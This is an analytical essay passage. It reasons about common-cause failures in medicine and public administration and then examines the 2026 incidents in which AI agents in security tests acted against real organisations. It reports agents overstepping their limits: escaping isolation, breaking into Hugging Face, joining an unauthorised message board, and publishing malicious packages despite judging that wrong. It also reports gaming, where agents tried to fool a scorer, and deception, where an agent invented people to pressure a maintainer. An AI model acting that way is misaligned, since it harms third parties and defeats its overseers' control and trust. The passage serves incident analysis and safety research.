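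Leaving faulty software in place can also do harm. If a fault had raised the miss rate to 10% in every hospital, the software would miss 250 cancers in six months, 50 more than the radiologists. On these numbers, withdrawing it everywhere would, on average, prevent more misses than it causes only if the chance of a general fault is above 75/(75 + 50), or 60%. One bad hospital out of 50 is far too little evidence for that. The hospitals' combined record could quickly settle whether the fault is general, because a general fault would have caused about 500 misses over the year instead of 250.

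The regulator could also suspend the software only in the hospital with the bad year. At worst, this would cause one or two extra missed cancers in six months, and it would protect patients there if the fault lay in that hospital's scanner or settings.

The opposite mistake has happened in medicine. In 1974, British doctors reported brain disorders in children who had recently had the whooping cough vaccine. Such disorders often first appear at the age when children receive the vaccine, so some will follow a vaccination by coincidence. The reports could not show whether there were more cases than chance would produce, but vaccination rates fell by more than half. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counts more than 100,000 cases of whooping cough and 36 deaths by 1978 in the epidemic that followed. Some of these cases and deaths would have happened anyway, because the vaccine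 didn't protect everyone. In *Loveday v Renton* (1988), the High Court found that the evidence did not establish that the vaccine could cause permanent brain damage.

The reports of brain disorders deserved investigation, but doctors and parents lacked a comparison with unvaccinated children of the same age and an estimate of how many children would catch whooping cough if vaccination fell.

The same comparison leads to a different conclusion for Horizon and MiDAS. Suspending prosecutions and fraud penalties while someone audited a sample of cases would mainly have delayed the recovery of some money. Continuing them put innocent people at risk of losing their savings, jobs or freedom. The Post Office and Michigan therefore needed much less evidence of a shared fault to justify a pause than a hospital regulator would need to withdraw software that finds more cancers than the hospital's radiologists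 do.

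## Were the 2026 incidents with AI agents isolated?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents had acted against real organisations without permission during security tests. The incidents could be separate accidents, since each test had its own mistakes, or they could share a cause, since the agents ran on similar models and attempted similar tasks.

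### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. Each agent gets a program with a known weakness and must exploit that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It relied on isolation to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

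OpenAI's August 2026 technical report describes how agents got past this isolation and found login details that people had accidentally exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private collections of code.

OpenAI also let in outside investigators from Redwood Research and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

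Many of the agents had impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved in OpenAI's own trials. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

METR studied the agents' motives for the attack by reading the reasoning they wrote out as they worked. The agents soon found a way to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they expected an automatic scorer to read their records and fail any agent that had cheated, so they looked for a way to fool it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags. OpenAI's report gives a simpler motive, that the agents were looking for solutions online.

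METR has strong evidence of what the agents did but weaker evidence of why the models were inclined to do it. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The investigators found no sign that these agents had lied to them but couldn't rule it out. They had no access to the research model. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at the days around the attack. Their agreed questions did not include how training had produced the behaviour or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

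### Two more disclosures

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own security tests. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The agents had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

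The three models involved reacted differently when they found signs that a target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs and continued each time. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that publishing a malicious software package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then reasoned its way back to the view that everything was simulated and published the package, which ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into one company but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

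Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, but this rate is a poor measure of how often Claude misbehaves when it has the chance, because the total presumably includes many runs in which the agent never came across a real system.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security challenge with seven models in late July. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

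| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got past the controls | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Instructions | Named the only permitted method | Set no limits on where to look for the flag | Did not say what was off limits online |
| Obstacles to the task | Many tasks were impossible | Agents in two of the three incidents couldn't reach the intended target | Some instructions wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed |
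| How people found out | Hugging Face noticed the attack, and a later alert led OpenAI to its own agents | A search of old records | An alert about unusual data transfers |

Hugging Face disclosed the largest of the incidents, a break-in, on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked its own agents to it. That timing makes it hard to believe that the break-in was a stunt to show off the developers' products. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were.

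### Can mistakes in the tests explain the incidents?

OpenAI had made a correction a few days before the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that a single configuration mistake did not cause the attack. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of a service that supplied them with software. It took the service offline, rebuilt it and closed the weaknesses it knew about, and tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents were on the internet again through a different weakness, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

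The recurrence shows that the first weakness was not the root cause. The root cause could still be elsewhere in the setup, because OpenAI had kept the shared service, the impossible tasks and the model. Proper isolation might have stopped the agents whatever they were inclined to do.

A fault at a test supplier is a good explanation for Anthropic's cases. In a September reassessment, Anthropic counted four incidents and traced all of them to tests that the same partner had built. A supplier's mistake can become a common-cause failure, since it can affect every developer that uses the supplier. But it can't explain the other two disclosures, because OpenAI ran ExploitGym on its own systems and AISI had opened the connection deliberately. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also draws this contrast.

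AISI's runs are therefore the best evidence that an accidental internet connection isn't the whole explanation. The agents did not have to escape from anything, and they still went beyond their task. Vague instructions may have contributed, since AISI never told them what they must not do online. Vagueness is a weaker explanation for the behavior of OpenAI's agents, which had clear instructions about the permitted method. Many of them wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but joined in anyway.

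The most plausible shared trigger is a blocked task. All three disclosures involve one, although each organisation had blocked its tasks in a different way. OpenAI's first warning, on 8 May, also involved a blocked task, when an agent in training had to use online files it couldn't open and tried to break through to the internet.

However, a blocked task is not enough by itself. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were at least 20,000 and the tasks were spread evenly, at least 4,400 agents had a task that no model had solved. At most about a quarter of those can have joined the main message board. AISI also found agents breaking the rules in some runs even though they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

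### What the model comparisons show

AISI tested seven models on similar challenges, so its results are more useful for comparing models than separate reports from different companies. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Unauthorised actions occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) and 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%). If both models were equally prone to such actions, a split at least this favourable to GPT-5.6 Sol would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

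That calculation treats the runs as independent, but they weren't. One agent left public messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. AISI says most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity, so the 2% figure overstates the evidence for a difference between the models.

The other five models committed no violations, but they had only 44 runs between them. A model that breaks the rules a quarter of the time, on average, would still have about a 1 in 13 chance of showing no violations in nine runs.

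Models from two developers misbehaved, so a fault in one company's training is less likely to be the full explanation. But the developers use similar training methods, and every incident happened in a test that told an agent to attack something with safeguards switched off. The shared cause could be that kind of test. The disclosures also came close together partly because Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's announcement.

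Lowenstein Sandler, another law firm, wrote that the first two disclosures did "not establish an industry pattern". This was a fair reading of two cases. AISI's 4 August report is stronger evidence of a pattern than a third case would normally be, because it came from an outside tester and involved both companies' models in the same setting.

### Did training produce the behaviour?

OpenAI's training reinforces whatever scores well, so when an agent cheats and the scorer doesn't detect it, training makes cheating more likely. In one case OpenAI found, an agent was supposed to recreate a program without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward.

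OpenAI then searched past training for similar behaviour. Cheating and attempts to probe systems outside the task had both become more common during the training runs that led to the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as agents passing data to one another, rose sharply.

These trends are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of the attack as an "outlier scenario" that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. More than a fifth of the tasks had never been solved, OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent, and agents had been leaving one another messages since May. Even if the combination is rare for a single agent, it was foreseeable with tens of thousands of agents running.

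The evidence still doesn't prove that training was the cause. The figures come from OpenAI's own review, which looked for behaviour the company already knew about. OpenAI reported no comparison with a model trained the same way but without the rewarded cheating. The Decoder reports that METR wants root-cause investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned remedies would reliably address it. METR's investigation of the attack didn't cover either question.

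The setup and the training may also be parts of one fault. OpenAI trained the research model during the weeks when agents could use the improvised message board and reach the internet. The model could therefore have learned from a hole in the test environment to look for such holes. Closing the hole would not remove what the model had learned, which would explain why the agents rebuilt the board so soon.

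The same model can behave very differently depending on how it is used. In preliminary tests after the attack, OpenAI found that agents running with the standard instructions and software of its products were more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems. This is encouraging for customers, and AISI also saw no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. But a hundredfold reduction is less reassuring for a large group of agents that can communicate. One agent started the main message board, and another found the login details that the rest used. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it.

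### Missed warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a test whose agents were using the board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. After the outage in early July, incident-response leaders still didn't understand what the board was or why it mattered. On 20 July, eight weeks after the first sighting, OpenAI connected its agents with the attack.

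Several observers therefore blame the company's oversight. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports the company's own conclusion that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, where alignment is the match between a model's behaviour and its developer's intentions.

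The failure of oversight explains why nobody stopped the agents, not why they misbehaved, so it is compatible with the other explanations. The Hugging Face attack was a systemic failure in both the agents' behavior and the oversight of them, because hundreds of copies made the same error and several warnings led to no effective response.

Anthropic's incidents were much smaller but also systemic. They shared a configuration fault that the checks missed from April until 24 July. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed anything. AISI caught its problem sooner. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, and AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert on 28 July. But it had no system designed to monitor the agents as they worked, and the worst attempt failed because a volunteer was careful.

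### Consistent aims and scattered errors

An agent may do harm by steadily pursuing something its developer didn't want, or by acting erratically. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure which kind of failure is more common. They gave models the same task many times and divided the error into bias, the part that stays the same from run to run, and variance, the part that changes. They call variance's share of the total error "incoherence".

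The simplest case has only right and wrong outcomes. If a run goes wrong with probability w, the average squared error is w, which splits into

w = w² + w(1 − w)

The first part is the squared bias and the second is the variance, so the incoherence is w(1 − w)/w, or 1 − w. A model that always fails a task has an incoherence of 0%, and one that fails it one time in ten has an incoherence of 90%.

The researchers tested models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their failures became. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but on hard tasks they were often no more coherent, and sometimes less. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that steadily improves a number, and found that bias fell faster than variance as model size increased. They conclude that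 future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

There are good objections to that conclusion. Incoherence is the share of errors that are scattered rather than consistent, so it can rise whether a model becomes safer or more dangerous. If consistent errors fall from 100 to 10 and scattered ones from 100 to 40, incoherence rises from 50% to 80%, although both kinds are rarer. A wrong answer to a science question is also weak evidence of what an agent would pursue with tools and several days to work. The measure compares final results, while an agent can reach the same aim by a different route each time.

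The 2026 incidents strengthen the last two objections. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 21% of its runs at AISI, so on this measure its misconduct was 79% incoherent. But the agent behaved consistently within the worst run, where it studied the project's maintainers, created false identities and edited its earlier activity when someone challenged it. When the only outcomes are right and wrong, rare failures always score as mostly variance, even if each one is a sustained, deliberate effort.

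OpenAI's agents also shared an aim. Some sabotaged their own chances of passing so that the group could learn more about the scorer. They wanted a passing score by any means, which is close to what their training had rewarded, and METR's findings can be explained without any hidden ambition beyond that. The paper prioritizes this kind of problem, in which training rewards the wrong thing.

Scattered errors and consistent aims need different corrections. Majority voting can remove scattered errors, but most of the agents on OpenAI's message board would have voted for the attack. Blocking a route works when an agent took it by accident, but an agent with a consistent aim will look for another route, as OpenAI's did on 8 July. In that case, developers have to change what training rewards, stop setting tasks that can't be solved honestly, or build containment that doesn't depend on the agent's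 good behaviour.

### What the responses imply

In their responses, OpenAI and Anthropic emphasised different diagnoses. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI calls its agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Anthropic judged in July that its cases were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software around the model.

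| Response | Diagnosis it fits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stopped training and running the research model and its derivatives on 25 July | Training gave this model a harmful tendency | Other models may have learned the same thing |
| Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and promised stricter checks on suppliers | The test environment was faulty | The models' conduct once they reach a real system |
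| AISI tightened internet access and added checks that tasks are solvable | The test invited misconduct | Misconduct on tasks that an agent can solve honestly |
| OpenAI and AISI expanded live monitoring | Oversight was too slow | Whether staff will act on the alerts |

Stopping a test or a training run gives a developer time to correct the problem, but restarting with the same rewards and the same impossible tasks only delays the next incident. OpenAI was right to include the model's derivatives, since they can inherit tendencies from its training. There was already some reason to look further, because on 19 July agents running on a different internal model, with different later training, had used material left over from the earlier break-in to regain control of the same software service.

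Anthropic's response went further than its July diagnosis required. The company said it would train its models not to go to the lengths that Mythos 5 had. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, also records a temporary halt in training and organisational changes. Anthropic would have had little reason to stop training if it believed the only fault was an open connection.

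OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the company tested the claim on the incident it had just studied. An earlier alarm might not have been enough, because staff received one on 27 June and let the test continue. The more valuable change is a rule that staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

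Outside investigators also help because a developer has reasons to prefer the least damaging explanation. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, with access to records from outside the period of its incidents, and AISI plans a METR review too. How useful such an investigation is depends heavily on its terms. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI shared over a thousand unedited records of its agents' work, but it also set the scope and could remove confidential material from the published report. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

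The most informative next step would be to vary one factor at a time in a sealed copy of the test, with decoys in place of real companies. Investigators could give the same model solvable and impossible tasks, then give the same tasks to versions of the model trained with and without rewards for cheating. If the misconduct stopped when the impossible tasks were removed, the main fault would be the test design. If it stopped only when the training changed, agents trained the original way would also pose a risk in other settings where they get stuck.
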